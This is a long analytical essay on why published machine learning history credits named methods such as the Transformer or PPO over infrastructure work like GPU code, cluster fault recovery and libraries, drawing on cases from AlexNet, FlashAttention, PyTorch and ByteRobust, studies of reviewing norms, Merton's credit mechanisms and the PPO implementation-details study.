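# Why published machine learning history credits named ideas over infrastructure work

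## What counts as a named idea, as infrastructure work and as credit

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People who tell the field's history tend to organise it around named methods, such as backpropagation or the Transformer. Some researchers complain that this leaves out the engineering that let those methods run on large machines. The complaint matters beyond fairness because people who forecast AI look to the past to learn what drives progress.

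The usual test case dates from 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A neural network consists of layers of simple units whose connection strengths, or weights, change during training. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), reports that the entry's five best guesses missed the right label on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks; one network alone had an error rate of 18.2%. The network became known as AlexNet, and more than 172,000 later works have cited the paper, according to Hsu (2025), *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a short history by a curator at the Computer History Museum.

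In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, asks who deserves credit for the Toronto group's network. He writes that its design and the way it learned would have been "extremely recognizable" to the Yann LeCun of 1989, who was training similar networks then, one of which Karpathy had just rebuilt. Nearly everything around the network had changed. Karpathy first credits the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger. He then credits the developers of Google Image Search, which helped to seed the labels on the training pictures, and the builders of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for piecework where people cleaned up those labels. Next come the developers of graphics chips (GPUs) and of CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general programs on them. He credits the three Toronto researchers last, for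 the "final assembly". Karpathy calls the many small improvements underneath the "dark matter" of progress. A commenter under his post offered a parallel from steam power, where James Watt's engine leaked pressure until John Wilkinson adapted a technique for boring cannon to make cylinders.

Karpathy's answer explains why the leap came in 2012 and not in 1995 better than it explains why it came from Toronto. Every team in the contest had the same labelled pictures and could buy the same graphics cards. AlexNet was trained on two of these cards in Krizhevsky's bedroom. Neither the pictures nor the cards can therefore explain the gap between AlexNet and the runner-up, which got 26.2% of the images wrong.

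But Toronto also had engineering that the others lacked. Sutskever recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his main doubt had been whether they had enough computing power for a convincing result, until Krizhevsky wrote some "insanely fast" GPU code. As Hinton summed it up to Hsu, Sutskever thought they should do it, "Alex made it work, and I got the Nobel Prize."

### The terms

A named idea is a method with a name and a paper that introduces it. Examples are the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and Adam, a popular rule for adjusting a network's weights.

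Infrastructure work is building and running what training depends on: clusters of machines, software that splits one training job across them, low-level code for the chips, data pipelines, recovery from faults, and debugging. Karpathy's "dark matter" also includes search engines and the hard-disk industry, but it isn't fair to blame a history of machine learning for leaving out hard disks. The complaint is stronger when it concerns work that people did in order to train models.

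Training a network means repeatedly running examples through it, measuring the error, working out how much each weight contributed to that error, and adjusting the weights accordingly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, regardless of speed, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training a 175-billion-parameter language model at Meta on 992 GPUs, each of which reached up to 147 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the cluster would perform about 146 quadrillion operations per second, or roughly 10²² FLOP in a full day. A day when the cluster is down adds nothing. Better infrastructure can therefore get more training compute out of the same chips without changing the method, by keeping them running or by raising their utilisation (the share of peak speed that a run achieves).

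An ablation is an experiment that removes or swaps one component to measure what it contributes. The AlexNet paper reports several. Replacing its overlapping pooling, a way of summarising neighbouring units, with ordinary pooling raised the error rate, with five guesses allowed per image, by 0.3 percentage points. Dropping "local response normalisation", a scheme that resembles competition between real neurons, raised it by 1.2 points. Spreading the network over two GPUs, which is clearly infrastructure work, lowered it by 1.2 points compared with a one-GPU network with half as many filters in most of its image-processing layers. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton ranked two-GPU training second among the network's unusual features, above the normalisation and the pooling.

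The apparent tie between engineering and a named method is misleading because the experiment measured the benefit of the bigger network that the second GPU made room for. According to the paper, the test was, if anything, unfair to the two-GPU version, because the one-GPU network was more than half its size. An ablation works well for a removable part but poorly for work that the whole run depends on, since without that work there is no run to compare.

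Credit is recognition for a contribution, through citation, authorship or a place in later accounts. A contributor can have one without the others. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) sorts its long list of contributors by what they did. The section on pretraining, the main phase of a language model's training, has 24 names under "training run babysitting" and 15 under optimisation and architecture. It also has headings for compute cluster scaling and hardware correctness, and the later *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) names leads for kernels (low-level chip code), hardware health and supercomputing. This is generous authorship credit for infrastructure staff. But the GPT-4 list opens with a request to cite the work as "OpenAI (2023)", so a citation credits the company and none of the people.

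### Four hard cases

FlashAttention is low-level chip code. Attention is the step in a Transformer that compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so a text of N pieces gives an N-by-N table of scores. The standard program writes that table to the GPU's main memory and reads it back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gets the same answer without ever storing the table. Its code loads one block of the input at a time into the small memory on the chip itself, which is about ten times as fast as main memory, and does all the work on that block there.

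The awkward part is the softmax, which turns a row of scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum over the row. No single block contains the whole row. So the code keeps a running maximum *m* and a running sum *ℓ*, the latter measured relative to *m*. When a new block arrives with its own maximum *m′* and sum *ℓ′*, the new maximum *M* is the larger of the two, and the new sum is

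e^(*m* − *M*) · *ℓ* + e^(*m′* − *M*) · *ℓ′*

The code rescales its earlier results by the same kind of factor, and the final answer is exact. When it computes the weight changes, it recalculates the scores instead of fetching them. It therefore does more arithmetic than the standard program, 75.2 GFLOPs against 66.6 in a test on the language model GPT-2. It still finishes in 7.3 milliseconds, compared with 41.7, because traffic to main memory falls from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4.

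Dao and colleagues call both of their techniques well established. In their acknowledgements, they say that their implementation started from existing code in Apex, an Nvidia library, and thank Young-Jun Ko, who wrote that code, for explaining it. Their own contributions included a name, a way of analysing the problem, and a proof that no exact method can do fundamentally better on memory traffic across the whole range of on-chip memory sizes. Those contributions were enough to earn every form of credit. *FlashAttention* has its authors and its citations, and four years later a survey, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), describes the FlashAttention family as a "shift in perspective". Ko's credit for the underlying code was the thanks in the acknowledgements.

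In *PyTorch*, Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) describe a library that many researchers use to write neural networks. They make little claim to a new idea, and attribute the library's success to "weaving previous ideas" into a design that balances speed and ease of use. The paper has 21 authors and thanks more than sixty contributors by name. It describes a memory allocator that keeps GPU memory for reuse, because freeing it can stall the program until the GPU has finished all its queued work. Most users do not know the allocator exists, according to Paszke and colleagues, but they indirectly credit it when they cite the paper.

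PyTorch itself relies on other infrastructure. In every benchmark in the PyTorch paper, it came within 17% of the fastest rival. The paper attributes this to all the tools passing most of their arithmetic to the same two Nvidia libraries, cuDNN and cuBLAS. Its reference list includes cuDNN, which has a paper of its own, but not cuBLAS.

AlexNet's GPU code is a different case because it was engineering inside a paper about something else. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton list the code among their contributions and released it publicly, but they give its address in a footnote. The 33 references in the version that *Communications of the ACM* later reprinted include the ImageNet dataset but not CUDA, Mechanical Turk or Krizhevsky's own code. Krizhevsky is first author and the network bears his name, but the name has come to mean the design more than the code. Hsu notes that many of the "AlexNet"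 repositories online are recreations from the paper. The museum could release the original source only in 2025, after five years of work with Google, which owned it. The recreations partly support crediting the named idea, since strangers could rebuild the network from its description, at least once other people's libraries supplied the fast arithmetic.

That leaves the scripts a cluster team writes to restart a broken run. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to the summary in *MoFa* (2025). After each failure, a person or program has to notice it, find the faulty machine, remove it and restart the run from the last saved copy of the model. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes developers who took turns on call and restarted jobs by hand because the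 software of the time could not recover by itself. At Meta, Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts in two months and estimated more than 70 automatic ones. The main text of their paper covers the hardware failures in one paragraph, and they released the team's logbook for details of the infrastructure problems.

ByteDance named its system for the same job ByteRobust. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that it identified 38,236 failures with clear error signals and 5,948 without them in three months. Failures without clear signals are harder to diagnose. Engineers once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find machines whose GPUs were silently computing wrong numbers. With ByteRobust, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. The paper appeared at SOSP, a leading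 conference on operating systems, so other researchers can cite the work.

### Where the line runs

These cases are hard to sort into ideas and engineering. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, Raffel (2025) sorts the people who build language models into camps, including one for engineering, but doubts that the work divides that way. One of his examples, the question of which changes to the Transformer best suit the hardware, belongs to two camps, and FlashAttention would too.

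A better predictor of credit is whether others can cite a paper, report or software release for the work. ByteRobust and the on-call rota both exist to restart broken jobs, but only ByteRobust has something to cite.

Software can be cited once it is released, but it often isn't. Apex, cuBLAS and Krizhevsky's code could all have been listed as references, but the papers above mention Apex in an acknowledgement, cuBLAS in passing and Krizhevsky's code in a footnote. Sochat (2024), in *Infrastructure Engineering*, finds that authors across the sciences often do not cite the lowest-level software and may take it for granted. A paper about the software makes citation much more likely, as cuDNN shows.

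The absence of a paper does not prove that anyone was treated unfairly. An engineer interviewed in OpenAI's *discovering the minutiae of backend systems* talks about the physical layout of the company's machines and making sure that a GPU uses the nearest storage or network device. Even when such work is vital to one cluster, a paper about it may be of little use to readers who run a different one.

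### The claim in five premises

The complaint that the published history undercounts infrastructure work is really a chain of separate claims:

1. Reviewers and citing authors favour named ideas over infrastructure work.
2. The people who do infrastructure work often do not write it up.
3. Companies often withhold what their staff do write up.
4. Historians build their accounts from what is public.
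5. Forecasters rely on those accounts.

Each of these premises can be false even if the others are true. FlashAttention counts against the premise about reviewers and citations, because low-level code did very well with both once it had a name and a theorem. ByteRobust and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) count against the idea that nobody writes this work up. The Beam report has a whole section on fault recovery, including network-card failures that made jobs hang when they should have crashed. The role of secrecy is less clear, because if companies hide their new methods as thoroughly as their engineering, the public record has less of both but doesn't necessarily favour ideas.

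Some histories already include the infrastructure work they supposedly leave out. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a popular account, holds that AlexNet would have failed without the ImageNet dataset and would not have been possible without CUDA. Hsu, who consulted Hinton and Krizhevsky as well as the papers, tells much the same story. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) told an audience of chip designers that the available hardware and software tools had greatly influenced progress in the field. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* agrees that algorithms get much of the public credit, but argues that the neglected ingredient is training data. AlexNet's creators lean that way too, calling the labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient" in an epilogue to the reprint of their paper. If they are right, giving more space to clusters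 and chip code would correct the wrong omission.

The premise about forecasters has the most practical importance. Lopsided histories do little harm to a forecast based on measured training compute and test scores, but they can mislead someone who argues from the history of the field. A reader who finds only named ideas in that history may well conclude that transformative AI must wait for several more of them. Another reader, who sees that the names have hardly changed while the models kept improving, may decide that size alone caused the improvement and overlook the people who kept the machines running.

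## What reviewers reward and what papers cite

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where volunteers review each paper and recommend whether to accept it. The first premise is that these reviewers favour named ideas over infrastructure work, and that authors do too when they choose what to cite.

One employee of a company might change a formula inside the Transformer so that the new model makes slightly fewer mistakes. Another might notice that the GPUs in a training job sit idle a fifth of the time, waiting for data, and rewrite the loading code so that they never wait. The job then does 25% more computation per day on the same machines. This may well be worth more to the company than the new formula, but the formula can be cited more easily.

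That route starts with a claim to novelty. Nearly every call for papers uses the word "novel", but organisers rarely define it, according to *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018). Its author thinks most people take the word to mean a new algorithm or model. The loading code is neither, even though nobody had written it before.

The method then gets a name, which lets other people refer to it in a word. Researchers coin names so freely that *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) calls for measurable standards for introducing and reusing acronyms.

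The method then has to beat its rivals on a benchmark, a standard test that many groups share. In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) describe the usual comparison as a test of the null hypothesis that the proposed method predicts no better than existing ones. A paper that cannot reject this hypothesis has a "negative result" and a poor chance of publication. In their guidelines, conferences ask reviewers to weigh significance, relevance and novelty, but these are hard to judge, so benchmark gains have become an easy substitute for them. Karl and colleagues admit that they have been frustrated by rejections of their own work, and they grant that many papers also consider efficiency or robustness.

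Taken literally, their definition would classify most good infrastructure work as a negative result. Faster loading code doesn't improve a model's predictions, and neither does FlashAttention by itself, since it computes the same attention as the standard program. Dao and colleagues improved test scores only when they used the memory they had saved to process longer texts.

Machine learning may not have enough experienced reviewers. NeurIPS accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and now accepts about 4,500. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) write that peer review in the field "places a premium on technical novelty", although real gains often come from cleaning data, tuning settings or applying an old method to a new task. They add that papers sometimes credit the wrong component for their gains. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate,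 an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations because they would persuade reviewers, though the colleague didn't think they would help readers. Even the paper that introduced Adam included a theorem about simpler problems than those neural networks pose, and other researchers later found a mistake in the proof.

Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that inexperienced reviewers are more likely to demand a new architecture and to be misled by an irrelevant theorem, while overworked reviewers resort to a checklist. They label this as speculation and did not study reviewers' decisions. They also give some evidence against the premise, pointing out that several of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful experiments on how to train networks, such as a comparison of ways to search for good settings.

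Authors tend to cite the top layer of the software they used, such as PyTorch, and leave out the layers below it, such as cuBLAS.

The loading code never gets written up as a paper. To get it into a conference, its author would have to show that other companies' jobs stall in the same way, turn the fix into a general tool, name it and compare it with rival tools. ByteDance's engineers did roughly this with ByteRobust. The extra work could take months and would do little for the job that prompted the fix. Reviewers therefore never see most infrastructure work of this kind, though engineers may leave it unpublished partly because they expect reviewers to be prejudiced against it.

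### The values in highly cited papers

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on what the field prizes. The researchers took the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 and read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all. They marked every property that a sentence presented as desirable. They trusted these sentences as evidence because authors write conference papers to win over reviewers, so the text reveals what authors think reviewers want.

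Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of the papers, followed by generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). Two annotators reading the same paper agreed on 87% of their labels. Allowing for chance, that is only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.45), but the annotators agreed well on how the values ranked.

Efficiency beat novelty by seven points in this ranking, which counts against the view that the field cares about novelty and ignores engineering. Birhane and colleagues also found that papers usually praise efficiency because it lets a method scale up. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency, or about 13 of the 100, valued needing few resources. Their random selection of examples includes a sentence praising infrastructure in one of the field's most-cited papers. It describes IMPALA, a system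 that scales to thousands of machines "without sacrificing data efficiency or resource utilisation".

But the efficiency category is broad. It covers speed and memory, but also methods that need less data or fewer labels, which may have nothing to do with engineering. In the sentences behind that 84%, authors mostly praise their own method for needing few resources to run, rather than infrastructure work such as keeping a cluster running for three months.

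Birhane and colleagues found that when authors described what was novel in their work, they mostly stressed a new method or theoretical result. Very few presented their paper as valuable because it applied an existing method in a new area.

The design has two weaknesses as a test of the premise. Every paper in the sample had already succeeded, so we can't tell whether claiming novelty helped or whether failed papers made the same claim just as often. The annotators also skipped the sections on methods and experiments, where authors usually describe the machines and the code. The study does establish that in successful papers, authors introduce their work as a method that performs well.

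*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) compares fields, which the earlier study does not. Jiang and colleagues used word-list classifiers to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022 in 86 venues. Abstracts in computer architecture and operating systems, where infrastructure work is the whole subject, stress efficiency and performance, while those in computer vision and other AI fields stress performance, generalisability and novelty. The two communities seem to promote their work differently, so an engineer trained in one may write a weak abstract for the other.

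The classifiers are fairly crude. They scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, and Birhane and colleagues had warned that keyword searches overcount whatever is easy to spot. Novelty is easy to spot because authors write "we propose". Jiang and colleagues found that novelty and efficiency tend to appear in the same abstracts, so authors with faster systems apparently tend to present them as new too. Jiang and colleagues have not yet checked whether any of the ten values is associated with more citations.

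### Why shared work is hard to reward

Researchers have studied data pipelines more closely than any other part of infrastructure work. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 people who were building AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, landslide detection and lending. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The title quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India.

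The interviewees said that work on models led to publications and then citations, which made people competitive for jobs and research residencies. Improvements to data were hard to track, so they brought little reward. The damage from neglecting data often showed up late and far from its cause. Two interviewees who worked on road safety found that a slight shift in a camera, perhaps because of the weather, could stop a system from detecting traffic violations. Some problems of this sort took two or three years to surface, and by then it would be hard to tell whose care would have prevented them. People who do prevent such problems have no visible result to show for their work.

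Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one such chain of problems. This figure measures how common the damage was. The claim that low status caused it is an interpretation, though the interviewees shared it. More than half of them worked at start-ups, and all were applying AI to practical problems with scarce data. People who build data pipelines at a frontier laboratory, where everyone knows that the model depends on their work, may have higher status.

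Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, explain why this happens to shared systems in general. A company can judge a product by its clicks and views, but networks, data centres, release tools and testing frameworks serve every product, and improvements to them are "much harder to assign value to". People take these systems for granted when they work and blame them when they break. In the loading code example, the extra 25% would show up as a better model, and the model's team would report it.

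Hutchinson and colleagues describe a loop that keeps dataset work undervalued. Once a dataset becomes a standard benchmark, researchers treat it as fixed and write about the differences between the algorithms they test on it. Nobody then needs to explain how the dataset was created, so its documentation stays poor, which makes the work even easier to undervalue. This argument is theoretical and draws on earlier studies of infrastructure, with no measurements of its own. One supporting claim, that papers solely about datasets rarely got through review at the top conferences, is also now dated. NeurIPS opened a separate track for such papers later in the year the paper was published, and in 2026 that track's successor, Evaluations and Datasets, followed the same timeline and overall process as the main track.

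### What conferences told reviewers in 2026

The official rules are now much more favorable to infrastructure work than the critics' accounts suggest. NeurIPS told its 2026 reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method", and that a paper is "equally valuable" if it evaluates existing methods in a revealing way or demonstrates improved efficiency. ICML used nearly the same wording but promised equal value to improved understanding and did not mention efficiency. Both conferences also ask whether practitioners are likely to use or build on the work, and a good training library should do very well on that question.

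Reviewers who say a paper lacks novelty now have to support the claim. NeurIPS asks them to cite the earlier work they have in mind. Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for language-processing conferences, has let authors report a reviewer who calls a paper "not novel" without giving references. The service lists this among common problems with reviews, along with rudeness.

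The rules still leave infrastructure papers in an awkward position. ICML reviewers score originality from 1 to 4, alongside soundness, presentation and significance, so a solid but unsurprising system is at a disadvantage on one of the four scores. NeurIPS (2026) introduced five "contribution types" in its main track to encourage a wider range of papers: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, and negative results. None is specifically for systems, and the use-inspired type requires a need from users outside the NeurIPS community, which rules out software that machine learning researchers need for themselves. A paper on restarting broken training jobs would go under "general" with most other submissions. It would still be eligible, and NeurIPS's 2024 call for papers listed libraries and distributed training among its topics. But NeurIPS gives its reviewers no special advice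 on how to judge such a paper, whereas it tells reviewers of theory papers not to mark them down for lacking experiments.

Reproducibility could be a further obstacle. Both conferences say a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce its results, but few experts have 9,600 GPUs on which to reproduce ByteRobust's results.

Specialised conferences fill much of this gap. MLSys, which covers machine learning and computer systems, lists efficient training, debugging and monitoring among its topics. Its research track selects papers on "novelty, quality, interest, and impact", the same four criteria as in its 2020 *Call for Submissions*. In 2026 it added an industry track with "no requirement for novelty or new methods", according to its *Call for Industry Track Submissions*. Companies can submit papers about systems they run, plan or have cancelled, as long as others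 can learn from them. The first author and most of the other authors must work in industry, so a university's cluster team cannot use the track. MLSys also requires references to list every author.

The examples that MLSys gives of suitable papers for the new track include PyTorch 2, DeepSeek's account of the hardware lessons from its V3 model, and Google's Vizier from 2017. All of them came out before the track existed, which complicates the view that the track could be read as an admission that the old criteria kept good engineering out. Their developers had found somewhere to publish, at least when they worked for a large company and had a system with a name.

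The older systems conferences have long accepted experience as a contribution. For years, OSDI alternated with SOSP as the main operating systems conference. USENIX, which runs OSDI, asks for "highly original ideas" in its *OSDI '27 Call for Papers* (2026), but it also says it values "quantified or insightful experience" and keeps a track for operational systems.

These venues weaken the claim that infrastructure work has nowhere to be published, but they also make it easier for historians to overlook. Birhane and colleagues drew only on NeurIPS and ICML when looking for the papers that best represent machine learning. A historian who did the same would miss ByteRobust.

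### Merton's two mechanisms

The American sociologist Robert Merton described two processes that can distort credit after publication, even if every reviewer has been fair.

In "The Matthew Effect in Science", a 1968 article in *Science*, Robert Merton argued that well-known scientists get more credit than obscure ones for comparable work. He named the effect after a line in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will receive more. Merton was thinking especially of papers whose authors differ in fame, and of discoveries that two people make independently. Readers remember the name they already know. He considered this unfair to the obscure scientist but partly useful to science, because a familiar name helps readers find important work among a large number of papers. Much of his evidence came from interviews with Nobel laureates that Harriet Zuckerman had conducted for her doctorate,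 and he later acknowledged that she should have been his co-author.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned a similar idea into a model of citations in 1976. In its simplest form, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to its existing citations plus one. Suppose two equally good tools have papers with 100 and 10 citations. The next author to cite one of them chooses the first with a probability of 101/112, or about 90%. The first paper therefore tends to keep its lead, which may have come only from an earlier publication date or a catchier name.

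Neither version of the effect inherently favours ideas over engineering, and PyTorch benefits as much as the Transformer does. The effect harms people who are late or unknown, and it does nothing for work that has no paper to cite. A small difference in who writes papers can therefore grow into a large difference in who gets cited.

Merton called the second process obliteration by incorporation, and discussed it in the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*. A contribution becomes such common knowledge that people use it without citing its source, and eventually without knowing it had one, so citations undercount the most successful work.

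This happens to ideas too. Hardly anyone who trains a network today cites a source for backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. So obliteration cannot by itself explain a bias towards ideas. But authors who use backpropagation still name it, so a historian can trace the term to its origin, whereas authors who use PyTorch have no reason to mention cuBLAS or the memory allocator.

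ZeRO, a method from Microsoft for training models too large for one GPU, is a case in between. Training with Adam usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), and twelve for a more precise copy and Adam's two running averages. A model with 7.5 billion weights needs about 120 gigabytes. Ordinary parallel training keeps all of this on every GPU. ZeRO in its fullest form splits it between them, so with 64 GPUs each one permanently holds less than two gigabytes and fetches the rest from the others when needed. PyTorch later built the same approach into a feature called fully sharded data parallel. Someone who uses that feature can benefit from ZeRO and cite only PyTorch, or nothing.

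### The century's most-cited papers

The most-cited papers suggest that researchers readily cite tools. In April 2025 the journal *Nature* published a list of the most-cited papers of the twenty-first century, based on five citation databases. Papers on methods and software dominate the list, well ahead of those on famous discoveries such as the Higgs boson. The highest-ranked papers include a technique for measuring gene activity, a guide to analysing interviews and a description of SHELX, a set of programs for working out crystal structures.

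Machine learning does very well on the list. The ResNet paper ranks first. It introduced a network design with shortcuts that let a signal skip layers, which made much deeper networks trainable. The Transformer and AlexNet papers are both in the top ten. All three introduced named ideas, but the list also includes the papers that introduced scikit-learn, a free library of standard machine learning methods, and the ImageNet dataset.

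Scikit-learn is hard to reconcile with the premise that machine learning history credits named ideas over infrastructure work. Its developers mostly implemented algorithms that other people had invented. They added working code, a consistent way of calling it and good documentation, and they are among the most-cited scientists of the century for it. They also wrote a paper and ask on their website that users cite it. ImageNet is just as hard to reconcile with the view that data work earns no credit, although the pieceworkers who cleaned up its labels did not share in that credit.

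Still, a list of winners shows only that tools can reach the top, not how a typical tool fares, and nobody compiles a list of useful software that goes uncited. Scikit-learn and ImageNet also have an advantage over cluster software because a student with a laptop can use them.

Comparing citation counts directly is risky because some tools have far more potential users than others. Almost everyone who trains a neural network could use Adam and cite it. Only people who train models too large for one GPU need ZeRO or Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for splitting a model's layers across several chips, and many of them work for companies that publish little. If Adam has many times as many citations as Megatron-LM, most of the gap could come from the number of users rather than prejudice. A fair test would measure what share of the papers that relied on each tool cited it. PyTorch would be a good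 subject because its users often publish their code, which shows that they used it.

### How much of the premise survives

Papers do not, as a general rule, cite named ideas over infrastructure work. Authors cite a tool heavily when it has a paper and they use it directly. They don't cite what that tool depends on, and they have nothing to cite when the work consisted of keeping a particular cluster running. Obliteration by incorporation affects infrastructure more than ideas, because infrastructure loses its name along with the reference.

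It is plausible that reviewers prefer new methods, but nobody has tested this well. Critics describe such a preference, successful papers are written as if it existed, and AI abstracts stress novelty where systems abstracts don't. All of this would also be true if authors had misjudged what reviewers want. The preference, if it exists, doesn't exclude infrastructure work entirely, since PyTorch and FlashAttention both appeared at NeurIPS.

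The evidence lacks a comparison of acceptance rates for infrastructure papers and new-methods papers of similar quality. Such a comparison is difficult to make from public data. ICML publishes the reviews of all accepted papers but only of those rejected papers whose authors agree to it, and those authors may not be typical. NeurIPS has contribution types, but none specifically for infrastructure papers, so the types can't be used to count those papers.

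## When controlled tests move credit away from the named idea

A reviewer who recommends a paper for its new method usually also accepts the paper's explanation for the higher scores. Checking that explanation requires repeating the experiments, and few reviewers have the time or the computing power. Other researchers have sometimes repeated the experiments later, under more equal conditions, and have often found that much of the gain came from work the paper barely mentioned.

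### How a weak baseline inflates an idea

Every training method has settings that someone must choose. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how much each weight changes at every adjustment. The network learns slowly if the rate is too low, but if it is too high, the adjustments overshoot and training can break down. Finding good settings, called tuning, can take hundreds of runs.

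People who invent a method tune it as a matter of course. The first version rarely works, so they change settings and fix bugs until it does. The baseline, meaning the older method they compare it with, seldom gets the same care. They may copy its score from an old paper or run it once with default settings. The gain they publish is then the sum of two differences:

(new method, tuned − old method, tuned) + (old method, tuned − old method, untuned)

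Only the first difference is due to the idea. The second would appear even if the idea were worthless, and this can happen without anyone cheating.

A comparison that gives both methods the same settings can still be unfair, because different methods need different settings. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapts a trained language model to a new task with little compute, by training small added matrices and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Researchers have published dozens of variants that they present as improvements. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 presented results at one fixed learning rate. They then tuned the original and nine variants separately, on models with between 0.6 and 13 billion weights. One variant, PiSSA, did best at about a tenth of the original's learning rate, because it starts training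 where the error surface curves more sharply and a large step overshoots. With each method at its own best rate, all ten finished within 1–2% of each other.

Engineers who speed up software can also overstate their gains by comparing against a weak baseline. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that tune the software for running language models, describes a piece of chip code that ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft but only 2.03 times as fast as a fair baseline. However, when a paper introduces a method, the named method gets the credit for any unreported tuning and coding.

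### The case of PPO

The best-documented example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent's policy is a network that gives the probability of each action. In a policy gradient method, the agent acts for a while, then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The estimates come from the policy's behaviour before the update, so they become unreliable if the update changes the policy too much.

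In 2015 John Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can stray. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let *A* be the action's advantage. TRPO maximises the average of ρ × *A* while keeping the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, below a fixed cap. The cap requires expensive calculations. Two years later Schulman and colleagues replaced it in proximal policy optimization (PPO), which maximises the average of

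min(ρ × *A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

PPO's clip function keeps ρ, the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, once the new policy has made an action that went well 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. PPO scored better than TRPO, and people usually credited the clipping.

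*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared the PPO paper with OpenAI's standard code for it. The code contained nine further changes that the paper left out or mentioned only as details. For example, it divided rewards by a running measure of their spread, initialized the weights with orthogonal matrices, lowered the learning rate during training, and cut off extreme rewards and observations. None of these changes depends on PPO's clipped objective, so TRPO could have used most of them too.

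The researchers therefore trained both methods with and without the changes on three simulated robots. The table gives the rewards, each averaged over at least 80 agents.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, plain | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO, plain | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with code-level changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with code-level changes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

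In the conventional comparison of the last row with the first, PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the code-level changes, PPO trails by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. By this measure, the changes explain all of PPO's lead on Walker2d, 79% on Hopper and 60% on Humanoid.

When both methods have the changes, PPO keeps about half of its lead over TRPO on Walker2d and a tenth on Hopper, but it loses to TRPO by 224 points on Humanoid. So there is no single figure for what clipping contributes, because that depends on the code around it.

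A separate experiment switched four of the nine changes on and off in all 16 combinations. It left out the other five because computing resources were limited. PPO needed three of the four (scaled rewards, the special starting weights and the falling learning rate) to reach its best scores.

Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether clipping does what its inventors intended. At the start of each round of updates, the old and new policies are identical and every ρ equals 1, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping. A large enough step can carry the policy well outside the limits. Clipping then keeps the objective from pushing it further out but does nothing to bring it back. In the experiments, ρ regularly exceeded the limit. The KL divergence, which clipping was meant to control, stayed low anyway, but its course depended on the supposedly minor code-level changes.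 It kept rising without them, and with them it peaked halfway through training and then fell.

Finally, the team removed clipping and kept the other changes. Rewards were 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, which they describe as little different from standard PPO. That description fits Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d PPO scored 425 points less without clipping, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) nevertheless reports that the two versions perform "indistinguishably", which overstates their similarity a little.

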